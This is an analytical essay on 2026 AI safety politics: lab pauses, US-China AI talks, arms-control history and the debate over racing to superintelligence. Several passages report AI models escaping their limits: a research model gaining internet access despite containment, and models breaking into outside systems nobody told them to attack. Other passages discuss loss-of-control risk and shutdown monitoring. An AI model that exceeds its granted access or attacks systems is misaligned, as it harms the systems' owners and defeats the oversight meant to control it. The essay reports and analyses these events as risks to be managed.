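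Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised access for outside evaluators, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", though Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya replied that Amodei was making a case for stopping open models and concentrating power in Anthropic. The full title of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that putting the agreement into practice is harder.

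President Trump was much less receptive. When someone asked him that week whether he would support slowing AI down, he cited China and said "whoever wins AI wins", according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026).

On 29 September, he published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that imposed no common limit on the speed of AI development. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive and later wrote that the accord encouraged steps similar to his proposal to give evaluators access.

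Berkowitz reports that anger about AI safety was already surging in Congress in the week of the essay. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a law that would require testing of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. In the same message, she asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China, so the company was using the rivalry to argue for export controls while also seeking a binding safety check. Congress doesn't seem to have passed such a law by the end of November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was still offering an "early outline" of one.

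### Developers that slowed down anyway

OpenAI had started to slow down before Amodei's essay. In August it paused some frontier training after deciding that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The pause also followed the break-in at Hugging Face. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed the critical rating, the first it had given any model, and accepted that Astra needed stronger safeguards.

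OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. The company said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It also argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals. It proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards worked before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model.

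On 18 November, OpenAI published new rules that strengthen the containment that had failed that summer. The rules cover research, use by OpenAI's own staff and external release, and a model needs a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. Models now train without an internet connection, and monitoring software stops a job if it detects that the model has reached the internet. For research jobs, a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

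Anthropic also acted alone, although in February it had argued that unilateral commitments made little sense. On 30 November it said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, which gives people some time to find faults in the model before it can pass them on. It also delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

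Anthropic wants the law to require a much longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. The gap between 14 and 60 days roughly shows how much extra caution the company thinks it can take only if its rivals have to match it, though a company may ask for more than it expects Congress to pass.

These steps show that competition doesn't always prevent developers from holding back, even when holding back is expensive. They are weaker evidence that a developer would put safety ahead of winning if the two really conflicted. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed failures that could have led to lawsuits or new laws, and the second lasted less than two weeks. Investors didn't seem to mind Anthropic's delay, since the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the new measures.

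Another report suggests that OpenAI has cut safety work. The *Financial Times* reported that in July the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Moving the team's staff elsewhere wouldn't necessarily reduce safety work, but it could leave nobody with the job of objecting to a release.

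### Chinese rivals or American ones?

Developers usually blame other companies rather than China for the pressure to hurry. Amodei wrote that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" could make the risks of AI more acute, and he said again in November that this commercial pressure was very real. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic of letting the industry police itself, describes a race for market share and investors' money that Anthropic was winning as it prepared to go public. According to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg see the race as mainly economic (The News International).

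The length of the pauses also points to domestic competition. If the United States leads China by several months, a pause of less than two weeks would hardly affect that lead, but it could let an American competitor release a better model first. The China condition wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from waiting longer. It also wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from adopting a 60-day wait instead of a 14-day one, at least for one model, though repeated waits could eventually use up the lead.

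When Anthropic explained why it had dropped its promise to pause, it spoke of "competitors" and didn't give China as a reason. The word could include Chinese companies but surely covers OpenAI and Google too. Anthropic does worry about China, though. Its paper on AI leadership in 2028 argues that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in developing AI. Elsewhere, in a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, the company wrote that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to agree.

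Foreign rivalry may matter most by discouraging the government from setting a limit for all developers. The other reason Anthropic gave in February was the lack of effective regulation, and Trump cited China when asked about slowing down. But Congress might have left the industry alone anyway, given how much money is at stake.

No published evidence shows that a developer shortened a particular safety test because of a Chinese competitor. The new outside evaluators could look for such evidence if they get access to release schedules and records of the tests that staff planned, ran and dropped. They could then compare how much testing developers cut after a Chinese company releases a strong model with how much they cut after an American company does. If developers cut testing only after American releases, the pressure is commercial. If they also cut it after Chinese releases, the evaluators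 would still have to find out whether the developers were worried about national security or about losing sales.

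## Can fear of misuse also bring rival states together?

President Trump cited China when asked about slowing AI down, so an agreement with China could remove one of the main reasons for not setting a common limit on American developers. The two governments resumed talks on AI in 2026, and the danger American officials named at the start was misuse by terrorists and criminals.

Fear of AI misuse seems to unite rival states when they fear a third party, but to divide them when they fear each other. A criminal group could use a powerful hacking model to black out Chicago or Chongqing, so the American and Chinese governments both gain if the model refuses to help. But if the United States fears that the Chinese navy will use AI to find American submarines, any measure that protects the submarines also weakens the Chinese navy.

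### How one country's fear can protect others

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use the term "positive linkage" for cases where states agree on what the threat is and what it endangers. One state's efforts to protect itself can then also protect others, even if nobody planned it. In a negative linkage, states see one another as the threat.

Their main example is an AI-designed pathogen. A government that fears one may require its AI developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or demand closer checks on orders for DNA that could be used for either medicine or weapons. It does this to protect its own citizens, but if these measures stop someone from making a pathogen, they also protect people in other countries.

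States may also share a deeper motive. Every government wants to be the only body on its territory that can use force on a large scale, and AI could threaten that by strengthening armed groups or becoming hard to control. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think national action is a practical place to start, because governments already have agencies and laws they can use. States could then negotiate over whatever they can't solve alone.

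A measure aimed at a rival can also help everyone. For example, guarding model weights against Chinese spies also keeps them from terrorists. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that this security makes AI progress less likely to speed up beyond anyone's control. But China would hardly regard protection against its spies as cooperation, so such a measure can reduce the danger and still leave the rivals distrustful of each other.

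The benefit to other countries may not last long. Safeguards on American models stop a terrorist only until a similar model without them appears. In May, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) expected Chinese models to match the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos soon. Similarly, a customer turned away by an American DNA supplier can try one in another country. Safeguards in one country therefore mostly delay misuse. This gives each government a selfish reason to want an agreement, since its own safeguards are more effective if the other side has them too.

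Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells don't assume the benefits will prevail. They warn that a state afraid of losing the race might even attack a rival's data centres. They conclude that how a government describes the threat, and the measures it then takes, matter more than whether it claims to be protecting the nation or humanity.

### The failed plan to control the atom

The atomic bomb is a hard test of whether a common danger can unite rivals, because by 1946 everyone knew what it had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. That March, a group of American officials and scientists, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. They thought inspectors could never reliably police such plants if nations owned them. If nations were barred from owning them, the existence of a national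 plant would itself be a clear warning.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American version of the plan to the United Nations in June. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Baruch had added a rule that no country could veto penalties for violators, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy all atomic bombs first and work out the controls afterwards. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto.

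Either order of steps would have left one side exposed. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories to foreigners while only the United States had bombs, and to trust the Americans to disarm later. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no good way to find out whether the Soviet Union was building some. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

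In 2023, the political scientist Nathan Sears offered a general explanation for such failures. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells summarize his argument, major powers may be able to agree on protecting humanity while that aim dominates the debate, but once national security dominates, rivalry pushes them to put their own power first. In their summary, this is the main reason attempts to securitize threats to all of humanity have failed.

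The events of 1946 fit this theory well. Baruch appealed to the survival of the human race, but each government proposed the order of steps that suited its own position. The theory is less helpful for working out what could have changed the outcome. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so perhaps no plan would have worked. There was also no reliable way to check compliance, a problem that even two fairly friendly governments would have had to solve.

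*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, examines what happens after such a failure. It uses nuclear weapons as a cautionary example of how societies adopt a technology that threatens their existence and then get locked into it, and it calls long-run reliance on these weapons a recipe for catastrophe. If AI follows the same course, the best time for an agreement is before armed forces build their plans, budgets and careers around it. The Pentagon's plans to expand autonomous warfare suggest that this period may end soon.

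### Why rivals agreed to ban biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a more hopeful case. It bans a whole class of weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union both joined it during the Cold War. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, partly because germs were unreliable on a battlefield and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Further American research might also have shown poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

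Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use this history to support positive linkage. They write that states dismantled their programmes for national security reasons before they negotiated the treaty. They add that the American decision, which was meant to keep such weapons from adversaries, lowered the risk for the whole world.

That is a fair account of the United States, and Britain had given up its offensive programme even earlier. But the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Russia didn't admit the cause until 1992.

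The convention makes cheating easy because it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each block an investigation. Governments spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose American companies' secrets.

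The United States and the Soviet Union seem to have agreed so readily to the biological weapons treaty partly because neither had to give up much. The United States no longer wanted the weapons, and the Soviet Union could keep its own if it hid them. Advanced AI is much more like the atomic bomb in 1946 in this respect, because the United States and China both want it badly and one of them is ahead. An agreement against AI-designed pathogens would be closer to the biological weapons treaty, because neither government needs a public chatbot that can help make a pathogen.

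The convention was mainly about what states might do to each other, so it is weak evidence on whether fear of terrorists can unite rivals. A better test came in 2004, when the Security Council, including the United States, China and Russia, voted unanimously to require every country to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. The resolution leaves each government to write and enforce its own laws, so, as with the convention, it was easier to get states to agree than to check that they comply.

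The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has stronger checks. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of it together during the Vietnam War, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. But the treaty requires inspections only in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, which exempts the nuclear powers. The United States and China might likewise find it easier to agree on checks for everyone else's chips and models than to open their own laboratories to each other. Such checks would help against terrorists, but they wouldn't slow the race between the two countries.

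### What the two governments discussed in 2026

Official talks between the United States and China on AI began under President Biden, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes modest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* attributes this to a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese team included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards politics and trade.

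The two sides also wanted different things from the dialogue. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated it as another way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate change, while the United States treated it as a specialised channel for managing security risks.

The main achievement of those years was a November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi Jinping that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even that simple statement took more than a year to negotiate, according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, partly because talks with Washington on the subject would separate China from Russia.

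The second Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the dialogue, but Anthropic's Mythos model changed that. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that shared alarm over the model led to quiet discussions before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. The two presidents agreed there to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Semafor reported that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent afterwards told CNBC the aim was to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models".

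Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, starting with cyberattacks and biology. In another text, it warns that small groups could gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had, and argues that neither country would benefit.

The two governments may have feared different things, however. Anthropic had given the American government access to Mythos, so Chinese officials had reason to worry about American spies as well as criminals. Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese commentators suspected Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

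The Chinese and US teams discussed AI in September alongside trade negotiations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the results in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The seventh item sets up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to the list, the two armed forces would also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

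The White House and Chinese texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), contain almost the same commitments on AI. However, the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), while the Chinese text uses "AI".

Neither official text names a particular danger, but Xi named misuse in the meeting itself, according to the Chinese readout described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). He told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. "Misuse" may cover more for Beijing than for Washington. China's rules for chatbots are largely about what the Party forbids people to say, so its officials might well count political criticism as misuse. An agreement would therefore probably have to name particular acts, such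 as making a pathogen or attacking a power grid.

On 10 November Bessent described a broader agenda that included avoiding misunderstandings, exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, and keeping human judgment in command. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), an account of the speech, Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

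Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's official readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), Xi said the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and keep it "always under human control". Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". Bessent told CNBC they had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Xi's remarks on AI in the Chinese readout don't mention military decisions.

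The meeting also provides some evidence that chip controls need not drive China away from cooperation. The United States had tightened its controls just beforehand, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), yet Xi still called for closer coordination on AI. But China had other reasons to keep the meeting friendly, since the two sides were also discussing roughly $60 billion in tariff cuts.

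### A Chinese warning about losing control

The *Qiushi* essay on AI risk appeared three days before the Shenzhen meeting. According to the blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the essay describes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI advances extremely fast. It warns that AI could then develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. This threat would not require a terrorist or foreign army. Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet.

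The essay matters because American opponents of a slowdown often assume that China doesn't take this danger seriously. A warning in the Party's own theory journal also makes it easier for Chinese officials to raise the subject. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers describe. According to ThePrint, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told reporters before the September talks that the Chinese side was worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. American officials often express the same worry about China.

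The essay doesn't call for slowing down and shouldn't be read as a change of policy, though jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Chinese companies aren't acting as if they expect a slowdown either. Zhipu, one of China's leading developers, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is a step towards the kind of explosion the essay warns about. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese developers increasingly believe in AGI but not in AI far beyond human ability. If so, they may expect AI to be powerful without expecting to lose control of it.

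### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

Fear of what armed forces might do with AI has also led to negotiations among many countries. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to write a text, and the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

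This is real progress after a long delay, but the weapons are advancing faster than the negotiations. The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command is scheduled to begin operating in October 2027, about a year before the experts' text is due. By then the United States will have officers and contractors whose work depends on these weapons, and the history of the bomb shows the danger of that kind of lock-in. The experts could still use rules that armed forces already accept, such as the American requirement that senior officials review most autonomous weapons.

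### Which fear has produced the most cooperation?

The table sorts the results by the main danger each addresses. It omits the incident channel because the channel could be used for all three, whether an incident is caused by a criminal, a foreign army or a model that has escaped its developer.

| How people describe the danger | Cooperation so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile state will use AI to attack | The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons; plans for a memorandum on military crises; the agreement on military decisions that Bessent described; UN negotiations on autonomous weapons | Limits on either side's military AI |
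| Terrorists or criminals will misuse AI | Bessent's stated reason for the talks; Xi's offer to prevent misuse jointly | A shared list of abilities that models must not offer the public |
| People will lose control of AI | Plans to exchange testing methods; Xi's call to keep AI under human control | A common test, or a level of risk at which both sides would stop |

Rivals can cooperate over the threat they pose to each other, as well as against a common enemy, at least where an accident or a misreading could start a war. The top row is the fullest, and it contains the clearest commitment, the statement on nuclear weapons. This is probably because two enemies still share one danger, a war that neither wants. The United States and the Soviet Union installed their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, without becoming any less hostile. This kind of cooperation makes a crisis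 less likely to get out of hand, but it doesn't require either side to build weapons more slowly.

Fear of non-state misuse seems to have done more to get the two governments to meet than to get them to commit to anything. They agreed on the incident channel in September, four months after the Beijing summit, while the nuclear statement had taken more than a year. That suggests a shared enemy makes agreement quicker, though announcing a channel is also easier than accepting a rule about nuclear weapons. An obvious next step, which would require little of either side, would be to agree to test their most capable models for help with biological weapons before release and tell each other the results in general terms.

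Concern about loss of control has led to the least cooperation so far, but it is the only one of the three concerns that gives both countries a direct reason to slow down. A developer can release a model once tests for biological misuse show that it refuses dangerous requests, but a model that might escape control could be dangerous even before release. In September, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss how to keep human control over AI despite their rivalry. The official results of that month's summit contain no limit on the speed of development.

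### Are the talks only talk?

Plenty of evidence supports the objection that governments can hold talks without committing to much. Public statements about the incident channel don't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement on military AI will work. The word "involved" could mean that an officer makes each decision, or only that an officer watches a screen while the software makes hundreds of decisions.

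The agreements also require little that the two sides weren't already doing. For example, American policy kept people in charge of nuclear decisions before the 2024 statement. The diplomacy has covered the most contested subjects only marginally or not at all. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that the new trade board seems to leave out AI, advanced chips and military technology.

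Some critics even think a dialogue could backfire, Semafor reports. China might, for example, use the promise of cooperation on safety to press for more chips. Brookings lists several issues the two sides need to settle, including how the talks relate to export controls and their approach to open models.

Still, an incident channel can be valuable without changing what anyone does in ordinary times. Tsinghua CISS warns that when two powers distrust each other this much, either could mistake an AI-enabled cyberattack for deliberate escalation. In the RAND game described earlier, the players' response depended heavily on whom they blamed. The danger became real in the summer of 2026, when American models broke into outside systems that nobody had told them to attack. If one of those systems had belonged to a Chinese bank, a quick call from Washington could have done a lot to prevent such a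 mistake.

The call would work only if the other side answered and believed it. A government that had ordered an attack would also say that its AI had escaped, so the caller would need evidence, such as records of what the model did. The other side might also refuse the call. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A channel the two sides use every month for small incidents would probably be more reliable in a crisis than one they save for emergencies.

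The objection is therefore right about the race but partly wrong about safety. Nothing the two governments agreed to in 2026 required developers in either country to test models for longer or train them more slowly. To show that the talks had changed conduct, researchers would need more specific evidence, such as a warning one government sent before the press learned of an incident, or a release a developer postponed because of a test the two countries had designed together.

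## When would racing be the safer choice?

In September, Garekar (2026) wrote in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that global cooperation on AI safety was unlikely before a major incident. A government that fears both a hostile rival and a loss of control may therefore have to decide alone how fast to go. Some people who take both dangers seriously think it should race, because a country with a long lead can be more careful than one level with its rival.

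### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the military argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay. He expects superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to follow soon after AGI and to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. A country one to three years behind might then be as outclassed as Iraq was in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31, and it won the ground war in 100 hours.

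Aschenbrenner doubts that even nuclear weapons would protect the loser. The winner might find the loser's submarines, sabotage its missiles with swarms of tiny drones, and shoot down any that it launched. A dictatorship that won could also make itself permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might turn against them, and obedient robots would end that dependence.

In his argument about safety, Aschenbrenner agrees that superintelligence will be hard to control and that developers may have to stop for, say, six months at a critical moment. A country that is two years ahead, rather than two months, can stop that long and still keep its lead. He expects any early treaty to fail, because if a few months' lead is decisive, each side will be tempted to cheat before the other does. So he wants the democracies to get far ahead first. They would then offer China a share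 of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting safety rules.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a similar strategy in October 2024, which he called an "entente". A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in AI, use military superiority to pressure other countries, and offer AI's benefits to those that supported it. *The Hopium Wars*, a critique by the physicist Max Tegmark, quotes the main passage.

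Amodei explained the link to safety a few months later, in an interview with Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk. He said that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months making its own AI safe and still be in front. If the two countries were level, Americans would have to worry both that China's AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate them. Amodei preferred holding China back with export controls to speeding up at home, because speeding up leaves less time for care. He also thought that one law could restrain all the American companies, while no law binds both countries.

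He has since become more worried about speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei admitted that taking time for safety was "in genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian countries, but he called even a substantial slowdown untenable. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the government to help build tools for slowing AI down if necessary (Fortune, 2026). When he called for a slowdown that September, he still assumed that democracies would stay ahead of China, but he was now willing to give up more of their lead.

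### The case against

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung name three dangers. A country that races might be overtaken, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it builds.

The leading country could be overtaken because its rival may respond by trying harder, or by stealing its model weights. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that AI companies can't yet stop a determined state from taking them. A lead that cost hundreds of billions of dollars could therefore disappear quickly. Aschenbrenner shares this fear, so he wants much tighter security at American companies.

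A lead might also have to be very large to be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels, where a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, which would make winning the race less valuable than racers think.

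A race could lead to war through haste or fear. It would encourage armed forces to hand more decisions to software, leaving people less time to think in a crisis. AI is also much harder to count than missiles, so both sides might expect to win. A state that expected to fall permanently behind might attack while it still could, and Taiwan would be an obvious flashpoint because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues also see reasons to doubt this, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over its data centres. But the more decisive an advantage the winner would gain, the more reason the losing side has to strike first. Aschenbrenner himself expects the early incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous".

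Racing could increase the risk of losing control of AI even if developers don't skip safety tests. *Against racing to AGI* uses a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as its capability stays below the level that developers know how to handle. Tests can warn a developer that its next model will cross that level, but the warning is useful only if the developer can stop. Racing therefore makes much safety research less valuable, in addition to reducing how much of it gets done.

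Supporters of racing reply that alignment researchers need more capable models to study, and that a race provides them sooner. But if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each model before a new generation replaces it. AI research assistants could make up for some of the lost time, but a developer in a race would be tempted to put most of them to work on capabilities rather than alignment.

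Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States would use a lead as Aschenbrenner hopes. It would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then care enough about safety to hold back. A president with an obedient robot army might also become a dictator. Amodei takes that danger seriously in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he ranks democracies with advanced AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among those who might abuse it.

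*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to Amodei's essay, criticizes him for never discussing the security dilemma. Amodei would answer the Chinese threat by matching and outclassing autocracies militarily, which Beijing could hardly see as defensive. This omission is probably the largest gap in the entente proposal, because a lead provides extra time only if the rival doesn't speed up enough to close it.

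### Weighing one danger against the other

Both sides of this argument weigh the risk of domination by a rival against the risk of losing control of AI. Racing is safer only if it lowers the first risk by more than it raises the second, where each risk is the chance of the outcome multiplied by the harm it would do.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that loss of control has a harm of 1 and domination by a rival has a harm of 0.3. If racing cuts the chance of domination from 40% to 20%, it reduces expected harm by 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. If it also raises the chance of loss of control from 5% to 12%, it adds 0.07 × 1, or 0.07, in expected harm. Racing is then slightly worse than holding back.

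If racing raised the chance of loss of control only to 9%, the harm from racing would be 0.04 and racing would be better. At 11%, racing would be worse. Nobody can estimate these chances to within a couple of percentage points, so two people with the same values could easily disagree about whether to race.

| What the example assumes | Gain from racing | Cost of racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
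| Loss of control rises to 12% | 0.06 | 0.07 | Hold back |
| Loss of control rises only to 9% | 0.06 | 0.04 | Race |
| Only to 9%, but the rival speeds up too, so domination falls only to 28% | 0.036 | 0.04 | Hold back |
| Only to 9%, but racing adds 5 points to the chance of a war with a harm of 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.065 | Hold back |
| To 12%, but domination has a harm of 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.07 | Race |

The last row explains much of the disagreement. Somebody who thinks a worldwide dictatorship would last forever should rate its harm close to that of losing control, and may then accept a lot of extra risk to prevent it. Somebody who expects foreign domination to be miserable but temporary should rate the harm lower.

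The example also leaves out the best argument for racing for people who mainly fear loss of control, which is that the rival could lose control of its AI too and might be more careless. Suppose the rival has a 40% chance of winning and your country has a 60% chance. If the rival won, it would have a 30% chance of losing control, compared with 10% for your country if it won. The total risk of losing control is 18%. If racing halves the rival's chance of winning but raises your country's risk of losing control to 15%, the total is still 18%. Racing would then reduce the chance of domination without increasing the total risk of losing control.

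Racing is safer only if the rival is much more careless than you are and your racing doesn't make it more so. If the rival's figure rose from 30% to 45% in response, the total would be 21%. Helping a careless rival be more careful is also easier than racing. Cutting the rival's figure from 30% to 20% would lower the total from 18% to 14% without any racing.

Rendall and colleagues point out that no country wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share ways of preventing it. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Amodei agrees, and told Schneider that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. Some methods for controlling a model might also make it more useful to an army, so governments would probably have to choose which methods to share.

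### Would the rival hold back too?

A country's best choice also depends on whether its restraint affects the rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show this with a table of payoffs, in which a higher number is better for the country choosing.

| The country's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, according to supporters of racing | 4 | 2 |
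| Race, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 1 |

Under the payoffs that supporters of racing assume, racing is the dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower payoff to both sides racing, because of the dangers. They also assign a lower payoff to racing alone, because they doubt that a decisive lead is likely. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant.

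The argument for restraint is weaker than it sounds. Under the paper's own payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better when the rival races. The argument therefore works only if restraint makes the rival less likely to race. With these payoffs, restraint has to reduce that chance by more than a third, for example from 90% to below 60%. The paper warns against reading much into the exact numbers, but any payoffs ranked in the same order would produce some such threshold.

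They suggest, however, that if loss of control is much worse than domination, a race between the two countries could be worse than letting the other country win. Holding back would then be right even against a rival that was certain to race. They take no position on that case because they think no country is certain to race whatever others do.

### Is China racing to AGI?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a country as racing to AGI if it makes decisions about advanced AI mainly to reach AGI first. China could spend heavily on AI and want its companies to beat American ones without meeting that definition.

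Two things suggest that the Chinese government isn't racing in this sense. Its main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI, and in 2025 it banned purchases of Nvidia chips, which a government desperate to reach AGI first would have wanted. The ban may be the best evidence available, though Beijing could have decided that depending on American chips would hurt it more in the long run than going without them.

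Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between companies and countries, and that many developers were giving away their best models. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

Some Chinese companies, however, say they are pursuing AGI or superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that its goal is AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said that his company was aiming for superintelligence. Alibaba had already planned to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Zhipu's plan for a model that trains itself suggests a similar ambition.

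The state has given some signs too. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence", although the Chinese term can just mean AI with many uses. The advice to leading AI figures not to visit the United States is a small step towards the secrecy that Rendall and colleagues looked for.

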